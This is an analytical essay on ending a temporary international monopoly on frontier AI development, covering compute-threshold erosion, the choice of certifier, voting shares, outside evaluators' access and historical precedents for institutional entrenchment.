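Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then modelled capability as

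*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The next table applies that rate to the worked example. It assumes the same 40 per cent efficiency and no improvement in the chips.

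| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 hidden H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 8 years | 325,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 16 months | 54,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 81 days | 9,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 14 days | 1,500 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 9 hours | 42 |

If detection and response together still take eight months, the inspectors become too slow after about 17 months, even if nobody hides another chip. After two years, a 90-day training run fits in a facility small enough for satellites to miss. New chips would make matters worse. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If an outsider's hidden capacity grew as fast, the two effects together would make training about sixteen times easier each year.

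The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, depending on which Llama family they used. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier halved only every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates yearly gains of 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025.

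A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that this result depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Removing those models would probably bring the result close to earlier estimates. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure progress at the frontier. But an outsider under a ban would be trying to reproduce a capability that someone else had already reached, perhaps inefficiently, so catch-up progress may be the better guide to how quickly outsiders could reach a capability threshold.

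MIRI's draft agreement starts with much lower limits than most proposals. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must keep it in a monitored facility. This rule is meant to make a large illegal run on unmonitored chips impractically slow.

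Even these limits would soon become ineffective if they stayed fixed. With sixfold yearly gains, work that takes 10^27 operations today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in just under four years. It would take a little over six years with threefold gains, the older estimate that MIRI's team uses, and less than two years with sixtyfold gains. After five years of sixfold gains, a cluster of 16 H100s could do the same work in about eight months. The run would still be illegal without approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

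*A Narrow Path* caps training at 10^27 operations and requires licences above 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Its moratorium is supposed to last at least 20 years. If the cap never moved and the operations needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, then after only five years a developer could legally train a model that would take almost 8 × 10^30 operations today. Koopmanschap and Barten criticise all eight proposals they compare, including this one, for not assessing whether their enforcement would still work as the compute needed for a violation fell. To find hidden facilities, *A Narrow Path* relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring, all of which work poorly on small sites.

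### The cost of keeping the threshold tight

The consortium could keep lowering the threshold, as MAGIC would. In an emergency, the head of the technical body in MIRI's draft could do this immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. A lower threshold would also put many more sites under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which MIRI's team doubts is possible and considers morally undesirable.

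It would help to track chips from the factory, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends over searching for data centres. One reason it gives is that newer chips do more work with the same electricity, which makes small sites even harder to spot. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their essential components, so inspectors could follow new chips however low the threshold fell. They would still have to find the chips hidden before tracking began.

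The alternative is to slow the algorithmic progress itself. MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and limit larger training runs to an approved list of techniques. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments would be watching scientists who had done nothing wrong, and some useful discoveries would never happen. The ban would also make it harder to check whether a consortium's alignment method works for other people, because outside researchers need practice with advanced models to do that.

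Even if outsiders were banned from research, the consortium could still discover more efficient methods, and one leak could shorten everyone's breakout time. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of its research capacity. Secrecy would therefore delay outsiders, but the consortium would eventually have to give up some secrecy to share its safety methods.

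Progress might slow under a ban even without restrictions on research. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress to better algorithms, but notes that finding them takes computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. Better algorithms may also bring smaller gains at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes research finding that the transformer's advantage over the previous design grows as developers use more compute. Outsiders restricted to small runs might not discover the next such improvement, or might not realise how valuable it was.

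These are good reasons to expect less than a sixfold gain each year among outsiders, but a drafter should not rely on them too heavily. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI systems cannot keep improving themselves without more hardware. Barnett and Scher warn that if systems able to automate AI research already exist, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. Countries might then have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to verify that they had kept no copies.

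### Conditions that might never be met

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true in ten years' time, there would be only a 33 per cent chance that all five were true. If every country had to meet them, one weak regulator could prolong the monopoly indefinitely. Finke raises a similar concern about requiring that a global AI project be created before restrictions are lifted. The condition might be "unduly unlikely to be satisfied", and any country whose participation was essential could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to join.

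Waiting also has dangers. Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal to slow AI will probably collapse if it lasts too long, and gives the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Hidden projects would have more time to catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually make verification impossible. The world would also go longer without AI's help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On this view, governments have a decade or two to get what they want from the agreement.

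Technical progress strengthens this argument by shortening breakout time. In the worked example, inspectors need eight months to detect and respond to a breakout. Breakout time is eight months longer than that after one year, but more than five months shorter than that after two. Governments that waited the second year for better enforcement would end up with worse enforcement unless they could cut detection and response to less than 81 days in that year. The clause should therefore require an assessment of whether another year is likely to improve the margin, as well as whether the margin is large enough now.

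Finke would force a decision by limiting the agreement to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose detailed conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This avoids an indefinite wait, but a deadlock could end the restrictions while the world was still badly unprepared.

It makes sense to treat the five conditions differently. Weak biological defences are a reason to keep the most capable models restricted, because ending the monopoly would give more people access to them. Failure to detect hidden training is a less clear reason for delay. If inspectors cannot find secret facilities, the ban is already failing to stop the developers most willing to break it, and extending the monopoly mainly holds back those who obey it. An extension would still prevent large, open training runs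 and keep some methods secret, so a brief one might be worthwhile while inspectors track down the missing chips. If inspectors are falling further behind each year, a longer extension would only make the problem worse.

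## Deciding who certifies that the conditions are met

Once inspectors have run their drills and outside teams have tried the consortium's alignment method, a person or body, the *certifier*, has to examine the results and make a finding with legal effect. A biased certifier could accept very weak evidence or never be satisfied, however carefully the conditions are worded.

Certifying involves both finding facts and deciding what should follow from them. Specialists are best placed to judge whether outsiders can train safe models with the consortium's method, but they have no special authority on whether a remaining 1 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to end a monopoly. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, separates these tasks. When a government wants to keep using a banned chemical, an expert panel reports on whether there are good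 substitutes, and the member governments then decide whether to grant an exemption.

### Six possible certifiers

| Certifier | Expertise | Access to secret information | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium's board | High | Complete | Low | Low outside the membership |
| A vote of member states | Mixed | Whatever the board must show them | Low | High among members, if they accept the voting shares |
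| An independent expert panel | High | Whatever the treaty guarantees | High, if nobody controls its appointments or budget | Low on its own |
| The UN Security Council | Low | Depends on inspectors | Low | Strong in law, disputed in politics |
| A court | Low on technical matters | Can request evidence | High | High on legal questions |
| A citizens' assembly | Low at first | Very limited | High | Possibly high, but untested |

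The board would know the most, but it would be deciding whether to end its own privilege. Governors who valued their power might find fault with any evidence that the conditions were met, while governors whose national companies were waiting to enter the market might accept too little.

Member states would have to enforce whatever replaced the monopoly, which is a good reason to give them a vote. But they would also have interests unrelated to safety. A country close to building its own frontier models would gain from an early end, and one far behind might prefer to keep its share of the consortium's profits.

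An expert panel could be competent and disinterested, but it would have to rely heavily on its own judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, and wants the evidence made public so that standards can develop. If a panel published only its verdict, governments would have to take it on trust.

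The Security Council can bind nearly every country, including those outside the consortium. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members, and either could veto a finding it disliked. Forethought lists a lower risk of Security Council stalemate as one advantage of an international project over a UN-led one.

Courts are more independent, and they can review expert claims without settling the science themselves. In 2010 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop Japan's whaling in the Antarctic, which Japan described as scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, and in 2014 ruled that it was not. Judges could similarly ask whether a panel had followed its own method. But the whaling case took almost four years, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model might fall a thousandfold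 in that time.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. They want it to help set the pace of frontier AI, so using it to end a monopoly would extend their idea. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares today's race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each will settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others. Developers and governments might slow down together if they could see their rivals doing the same. Landemore and Tang think this takes a witness whom every side trusts. Evaluators hired by a company and using that company's own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

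If organisers drew 1,000 members by lottery in proportion to population, about 42 would be American and about 350 would come from India and China. That would give most of humanity far more say than a vote weighted by investment would. But it could expose members from authoritarian countries to pressure at home, so they would need at least secret ballots.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies can develop robust norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. Their members usually lack the specialised knowledge, and giving them the information they need could be dangerous. The same objection applies to asking an assembly to judge a safety case, which might include details of how to train a frontier model. An assembly could more sensibly decide, before anyone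 has seen the results, how much risk people should accept in return for ending the monopoly.

### The votes in MacAskill's draft

MacAskill's treaty relies mostly on a vote of its members. Members vote in proportion to their equity, and major decisions, including treaty amendments, need two thirds of the vote. The United States has 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, and later buyers can acquire the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

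If all this equity carries votes, everyone except the United States has 48 per cent between them, so the United States can block any ending that requires an amendment. Together with the other founders it has 67 per cent, just above the 66.7 per cent required. If the eight have equal stakes, losing one would leave the coalition with about 65 per cent, and it would need support from elsewhere.

Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent, but they get no votes. Forethought's draft does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought all 23 points and these did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make major decisions alone. It would reach the necessary two thirds once companies held 22 points, and might also have two thirds before anyone had bought this equity.

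It is also unclear whether non-members in good standing can vote, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table shows how much these details matter.

| Shares that count | United States alone | United States and other founders | Everyone except the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52% | 67% | 48% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | 42.2% |
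| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 87% | 32.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% | 22.4% |

The main text of MacAskill's proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule. If the treaty followed the appendix and the count left out the later buyers' shares, the United States alone could end the monopoly or make it permanent. The rule would prevent that, but it would not help the other members end the monopoly against American wishes.

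Changing the compute threshold and approving individual training runs are not on the list of major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. A simple majority would be enough, and the United States always has one. It could block a formal end to the ban while raising the threshold far enough for American companies to train what they wanted. The draft also leaves open who appoints the experts who may decide when AGI has arrived. By default, that too would need only a simple majority, so the United States could choose the people whose finding starts the five-year deadline. A drafter who wanted to prevent this could add all three decisions to the list and keep the founders' rule.

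### Iraq and the reverse veto

The UN sanctions on Iraq show what can happen when inspectors establish the facts but a single government can block action on them. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In April 1991, after the war, Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. The IAEA would inspect the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the rest.

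The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. The test for ending the ban on selling goods to Iraq was vaguer. The Council would review that ban every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". Neither ban had an expiry date, so ending either would take a new decision, with at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

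The legal scholar David Caron analysed this reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). One permanent member could keep the sanctions in force even if the other fourteen members wanted to end them. Caron suggested that the Council could avoid this if the resolution creating a measure set a different voting rule for ending it.

The United States soon made clear that disarmament might not be enough to end the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein remained in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Resolution 687 did not require a change of government, but the American veto allowed Washington to add that condition in practice, which gave Iraq's leaders less reason to cooperate.

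The inspectors' findings were mixed. In October 1997 the IAEA reported no indication that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of material for nuclear weapons. UNSCOM never reached a similar conclusion about the chemical and biological programmes. It had good reasons for caution, because Iraq had obstructed its work for years and had not admitted to making biological weapons until 1995. Even without a veto, a careful Council might well have kept some sanctions in place.

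UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's leaders. The Security Council created a new inspectorate in 1999 and offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated. Each suspension would lapse unless the Council renewed it, so a permanent member could have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal. Iraq rejected the offer.

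Most of the sanctions on Iraq ended in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its hidden stock of chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme. The sanctions had stayed in place for about twelve years after much of what they were meant to eliminate was gone.

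A consortium could repeat both mistakes. One powerful member might accept that alignment was solved but refuse to end the monopoly until a rival changed its government. To prevent this, the treaty could require members who vote to continue the monopoly to justify their vote by a listed condition that has not been met. Inspectors could also misuse their access. An expert on loan from a national intelligence agency could learn valuable training methods while checking whether they were safe, so panel members should not report to their home governments.

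### The IANA transition and a contract that lapsed

The United States gave up a privileged position much more smoothly in 2016. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is a set of technical functions that keep internet addresses unique, including maintaining the master list of top-level domains (such as .org and .uk) and allocating blocks of numerical addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, performed these functions under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

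In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to hand its supervisory role to the internet's users, companies and technical organisations. It published criteria for an acceptable plan, which had to have broad support, preserve governance by these groups, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers and keep the internet open. The NTIA also said it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

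ICANN then brought the groups together to write the plan. They also demanded stronger powers over ICANN, including the power to remove its board, because they would lose the American government as a check on it. The contract was due to expire in September 2015, but the plan was not finished, so the NTIA extended the contract by a year. The groups submitted the plan in March 2016, and in June the NTIA found that it met the criteria.

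Opponents in Congress failed to block the transition. Four states then sued, arguing that the government was giving away federal property without Congress's approval. A judge refused to intervene on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired that night.

The NTIA wrote the criteria, judged whether the plan met them and held the power it was giving up, so it was hardly an independent certifier. The process probably succeeded partly because the criteria were public and the contract would lapse by default. Once the NTIA had accepted the plan, opponents needed a vote or a court order to block it. The one extension also had a fixed length and a clear purpose.

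The stakes were far lower, however, than they would be for a consortium. ICANN was already doing the work and continued without the contract, and American oversight had become an embarrassment in disputes over internet governance. A government that gave up a monopoly on frontier AI could lose a large economic and military advantage. The transition is good evidence that published criteria and a default of expiry help a willing government give up control, but weak evidence that they would work on an unwilling one.

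### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Whoever finds the facts needs access to information that the consortium would prefer to keep secret. AI companies began experimenting with such access in autumn 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. It cited as a precedent the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours.

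Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now work at Anthropic with equipment and workspace from the company (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

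These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not check how METR had chosen between them.

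A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day that even a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026).

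A consortium would have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because a leaked training method could shorten every outsider's breakout time. But its members would need to see the evidence before deciding whether to end a worldwide ban. The panel could apply Byrne's suggestion by publishing its conclusions and methods and giving the unredacted evidence to security-cleared representatives of every member. Including governments with opposing interests would make it harder for one side to hide an inconvenient finding.

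OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge.

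The non-profit Transluce has published the terms of its pilot assessment with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and can read the raw reasoning of a few models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

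A consortium would make a serious mistake by copying the ban on publishing results about internal models. Its most capable models might all be internal, so the ban could cover nearly everything the public most needed to know. Letting the consortium control staffing is also risky. It needs to keep out spies, but it could use the same power to keep out critics, so someone outside the consortium should hear appeals.

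Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. This restriction protects the company from rumours, but an employee's warning may be the only evidence of a problem. A treaty could let the panel report such warnings confidentially to the members without the consortium's confirmation.

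Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic nevertheless pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. A consortium's members could fund the panel directly and set its budget for several years at a time, so nobody could threaten to cut it just before an important finding.

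Both companies granted this access voluntarily and can presumably narrow or withdraw it. A certifier would need a legal right to access covering all of development. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, so the panel would have to inspect those too.

### Requiring both a finding and a decision

The simplest way to combine these bodies is to let a finding take effect automatically, as the IAEA's report on Iran did in January 2016. That prevents a reverse veto. But judging alignment takes more than checking a list of completed tasks, and governments may be unwilling to let a few experts end the monopoly without a vote.

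Ending the monopoly could instead require both a favourable finding from a panel and a favourable vote. Suppose the panel and the voters would each approve an ending 10 per cent of the time when the world was not ready, and reject one 20 per cent of the time when it was. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both approvals would reduce the chance of wrongly ending the monopoly to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of wrongly keeping it to 36 per cent, because either body could block the ending. In practice the vote would add less protection, since the voters would rely on the panel's evidence.

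Requiring both approvals makes sense for an early expiry date, when ending the monopoly by mistake would be especially dangerous. But it also recreates the reverse veto, because under MacAskill's voting shares the United States could keep the monopoly in place even after every expert had found that the conditions were met.

A better rule for later dates might let the panel's finding set the default. If the panel found that the conditions were met, the monopoly would end after 90 days unless two thirds of the votes were for keeping it. If the panel found that they were not met, the monopoly would continue until the next assessment unless two thirds of the votes were for ending it. Members would still have the final decision, but they would need broad agreement to override the panel's finding.

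If all equity votes, the United States' 52 per cent is enough to block a motion to end the monopoly but too little to pass a motion to keep it. After a favourable finding, Washington would therefore need other members' votes to keep the monopoly. If the count left out the later buyers' shares, the United States would have 67.5 per cent and could override the panel on its own, so this design also needs the rule that two thirds of the founders must agree.

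The treaty also has to cover cases where the panel makes no finding, perhaps because its members disagree or because governments have blocked appointments, as they did with the experts on Iran. Keeping the monopoly would be reasonable if this happened at the first expiry date. If the same rule applied at later dates, any government that wanted the monopoly to continue could prolong it by sabotaging the panel, so the monopoly should then lapse unless the treaty's members vote to extend it.

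A citizens' assembly could set the acceptable level of risk, with the members' approval, before the panel began work, and a court could settle procedural disputes within a strict time limit. The hardest remaining problem is appointing the panel, because its findings would carry a lot of weight. Rival groups of members could each choose some of the experts, for single terms that nobody could cut short, and a favourable finding could require support from experts chosen by different groups. That would make it harder for one country to capture the panel but easier for a determined group to block a favourable finding.

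## Keeping a temporary monopoly from becoming permanent

The monopoly may outlast its purpose even if the treaty sets an expiry date, lists conditions for ending it and appoints an impartial panel, because the people who could end it would rather keep it. *Entrenchment* is when a body created for a limited time becomes hard to end. It can happen without a conspiracy, since members may have a sensible reason for each extension and still find after forty years that the institution has become permanent without anyone voting for that.

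### How entrenchment happens

The simplest reason a temporary monopoly could become permanent is that people gain from the body that runs it. Staff have careers to protect, but in a consortium the members might be the bigger obstacle to ending it. Forethought's draft treaty would share the profits with members and with outsiders that obey the ban. That gives outsiders a reason to comply, but also to want the monopoly to continue.

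The consortium would also have the most influence over the evidence about how much danger remained. Its researchers would choose which experiments to run on frontier systems and see the results first. They could prolong the monopoly without falsifying anything, for instance by treating every failed test as a reason for more research and every passed test as a reason for a harder test. Managers might also judge the consortium's systems more leniently than outsiders' systems, and conclude that the consortium was safe enough to expand while everyone else was too dangerous to license.

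Criteria can also shift. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) describes how officials and friendly governments find new work for an organisation that has lost its original purpose. After the Cold War, the American senator Richard Lugar said that NATO should go "out-of-area or out-of-business", and it later ran military operations from the Balkans to Afghanistan.

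The criteria for ending a consortium's monopoly could shift without anyone rewriting them. If the monopoly ends once researchers have solved alignment for "the most capable systems", the consortium postpones its own expiry each time it builds a more capable one. The treaty's drafters can prevent this by specifying a fixed level of capability and requiring a separate decision about anything above it.

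Outsiders may also lose the ability to take over development. The American nuclear weapons programme stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. By the time the programme needed more in the 2000s, it had few records and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to the Government Accountability Office. If a ban kept outsiders from training frontier models for fifteen years, members might honestly conclude that no company or university was ready to do it safely.

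### How often international organisations end

Many political scientists have assumed that international organisations rarely die. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) tested this by tracing 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Successors replaced 61 of these, members dissolved 58, 48 faded into inactivity, and 40 merged with or joined another organisation. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002.

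The last figure is weak evidence against sunset clauses, because most founding treaties have no expiry date, and the dataset leaves out some temporary bodies and all those that another organisation created. It does not show how often a sunset clause works when a treaty has one. But it does mean drafters have very few examples of planned expiry to copy.

Outside shocks are a leading cause of closure among international organisations. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) reports that 35 per cent of existing organisations ended between 1914 and 1923, compared with 3 per cent per decade between 1900 and 1913. A consortium's members can't reasonably rely on a shock like the First World War to end their monopoly.

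About half of the organisations that ended did so within twenty years of founding, and the risk of ending levelled off at around fifty years. Each additional member state was associated with a roughly 3 per cent lower risk of ending at any given time, partly because successful organisations attract members. This suggests that a consortium would be easiest to close while young and small. Recruiting more members would make the monopoly fairer but give more governments a stake in keeping it.

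Large organisations are harder to close. Dijkstra and Debre classed an organisation as major if it had a large membership, a substantial staff or strong institutions, and found that 10 per cent of major organisations had ended, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. An earlier study, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020), analysed the survival of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death. Large bureaucracies were better at coping with outside pressure. A consortium would probably have a large staff, and AI systems might let even a small staff do the work of a large one.

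An organisation can survive without achieving anything. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 organisations set up to promote free trade among their members, using data for 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as their economies and locations would predict. If it met but its members traded less than that, Gray called it a "zombie". Organisations were alive in about 52 per cent of the yearly observations, zombies in 38 per cent and dead in 10 per cent.

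Trade is a crude measure of usefulness. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade, but it took on security work in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat regular meetings as evidence that a body is doing its job.

A consortium would probably not become a zombie. Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were based in cities where talented people wanted to work. A consortium would have excellent staff and considerable independence, so its members should worry more that it will keep finding new things to do. Gray has since proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, and a consortium's reviewers could use this method to spot such expansion early.

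### Temporary powers that governments kept renewing

In 1973 a US Senate committee reported that four declarations of national emergency were still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency. The usual explanation is that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreement that freed the hostages.

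US national emergencies lapse by default, but this is a weak limit because the president, who holds the emergency powers, can renew them alone. More than forty emergencies were in force by 2025. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote. In 2019, Donald Trump vetoed a vote by both houses to end the emergency at the Mexican border, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

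Texas has had better results by giving the decision to somebody else. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies face abolition about every twelve years unless the legislature passes a bill to keep them. A commission made up mostly of legislators, with its own staff, studies each agency, holds hearings and recommends whether to continue it. By the commission's count, the state has abolished about forty agencies and merged or transferred around fifty more. Most of the abolished agencies were small, while larger ones usually survived with new rules, so the reviews have been better at reforming important bodies than at ending them.

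The Texan default can put an agency at risk for unrelated reasons. In 2017 the renewal of the state medical board got caught up in a separate political dispute, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. Reviews also take a lot of work. About three dozen states passed sunset laws after Colorado introduced the first in 1976, and around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. A consortium would be a single body with very high stakes, so its members could review it much more thoroughly than a state can review a minor licensing board.

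The UN agency for Palestinian refugees, UNRWA, is a harder case. The General Assembly created it in 1949 and intended direct relief to stop by the end of 1950 unless the Assembly decided otherwise. The Assembly has renewed the agency's mandate ever since, most recently until June 2029. UNRWA began with about 750,000 refugees and now has nearly six million registered, including descendants.

UNRWA's supporters can fairly object that the agency has lasted because the need has lasted. There has been no political settlement, and closing the agency would leave people without schools and clinics. Critics reply that registering descendants helps prolong the problem, though the UN's main refugee agency also often counts the children of refugees in long-running crises. A long life alone is therefore poor evidence that a body has become entrenched. Better tests are whether governments would create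 it today, whether anyone else could do its work, and whether its own actions prolong the need for it.

A consortium might pass the first test for a long time, because the danger from advanced AI could persist. It would have more trouble with the other two, because its ban would keep others from learning to do the work and its research would keep producing more powerful systems to worry about.

### Why two relief organisations closed

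Forty-four governments founded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) in 1943 to help countries recover from the Second World War. It still had thousands of staff and much left to do when it ended most of its work in 1947. The United States, which had supplied nearly three quarters of its money, had decided to stop, partly because it did not want to keep paying for aid to countries under Soviet influence.

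The International Refugee Organization took over UNRRA's work with displaced people, resettled about a million of them, and closed in 1952 after a short extension. Dijkstra and Debre attribute its closure to a disappearing demand for cooperation. Its members wrote off what they had invested in it, and its officials had little power to resist.

Both bodies had a task that could shrink, members who were paying for it, no large income of their own, and other organisations ready to take over what remained. UNRWA lacks a task that can shrink. The United States supplied most of its money in the 1950s and 1960s, but the agency later relied more on other donors, whose money kept it going when the United States cut off funding in 2018.

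Two closures are too few to show which of these features mattered most, but the comparison is discouraging for a consortium. Its members would give up profits and military advantages by closing it, instead of saving money. Their remaining work also wouldn't shrink the way a list of refugees does, because research can always reveal another danger.

The European Commission that controlled navigation on the lower Danube may be a closer precedent. Governments set it up in 1856, and it lasted until 1939. It collected its own dues from ships, could borrow on private markets, and had its own vessels, police and courts. It could also issue binding rules without its members' direct approval. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that its authority and expertise helped it survive the First World War, which most European organisations did not.

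### When a consortium no longer needs its members

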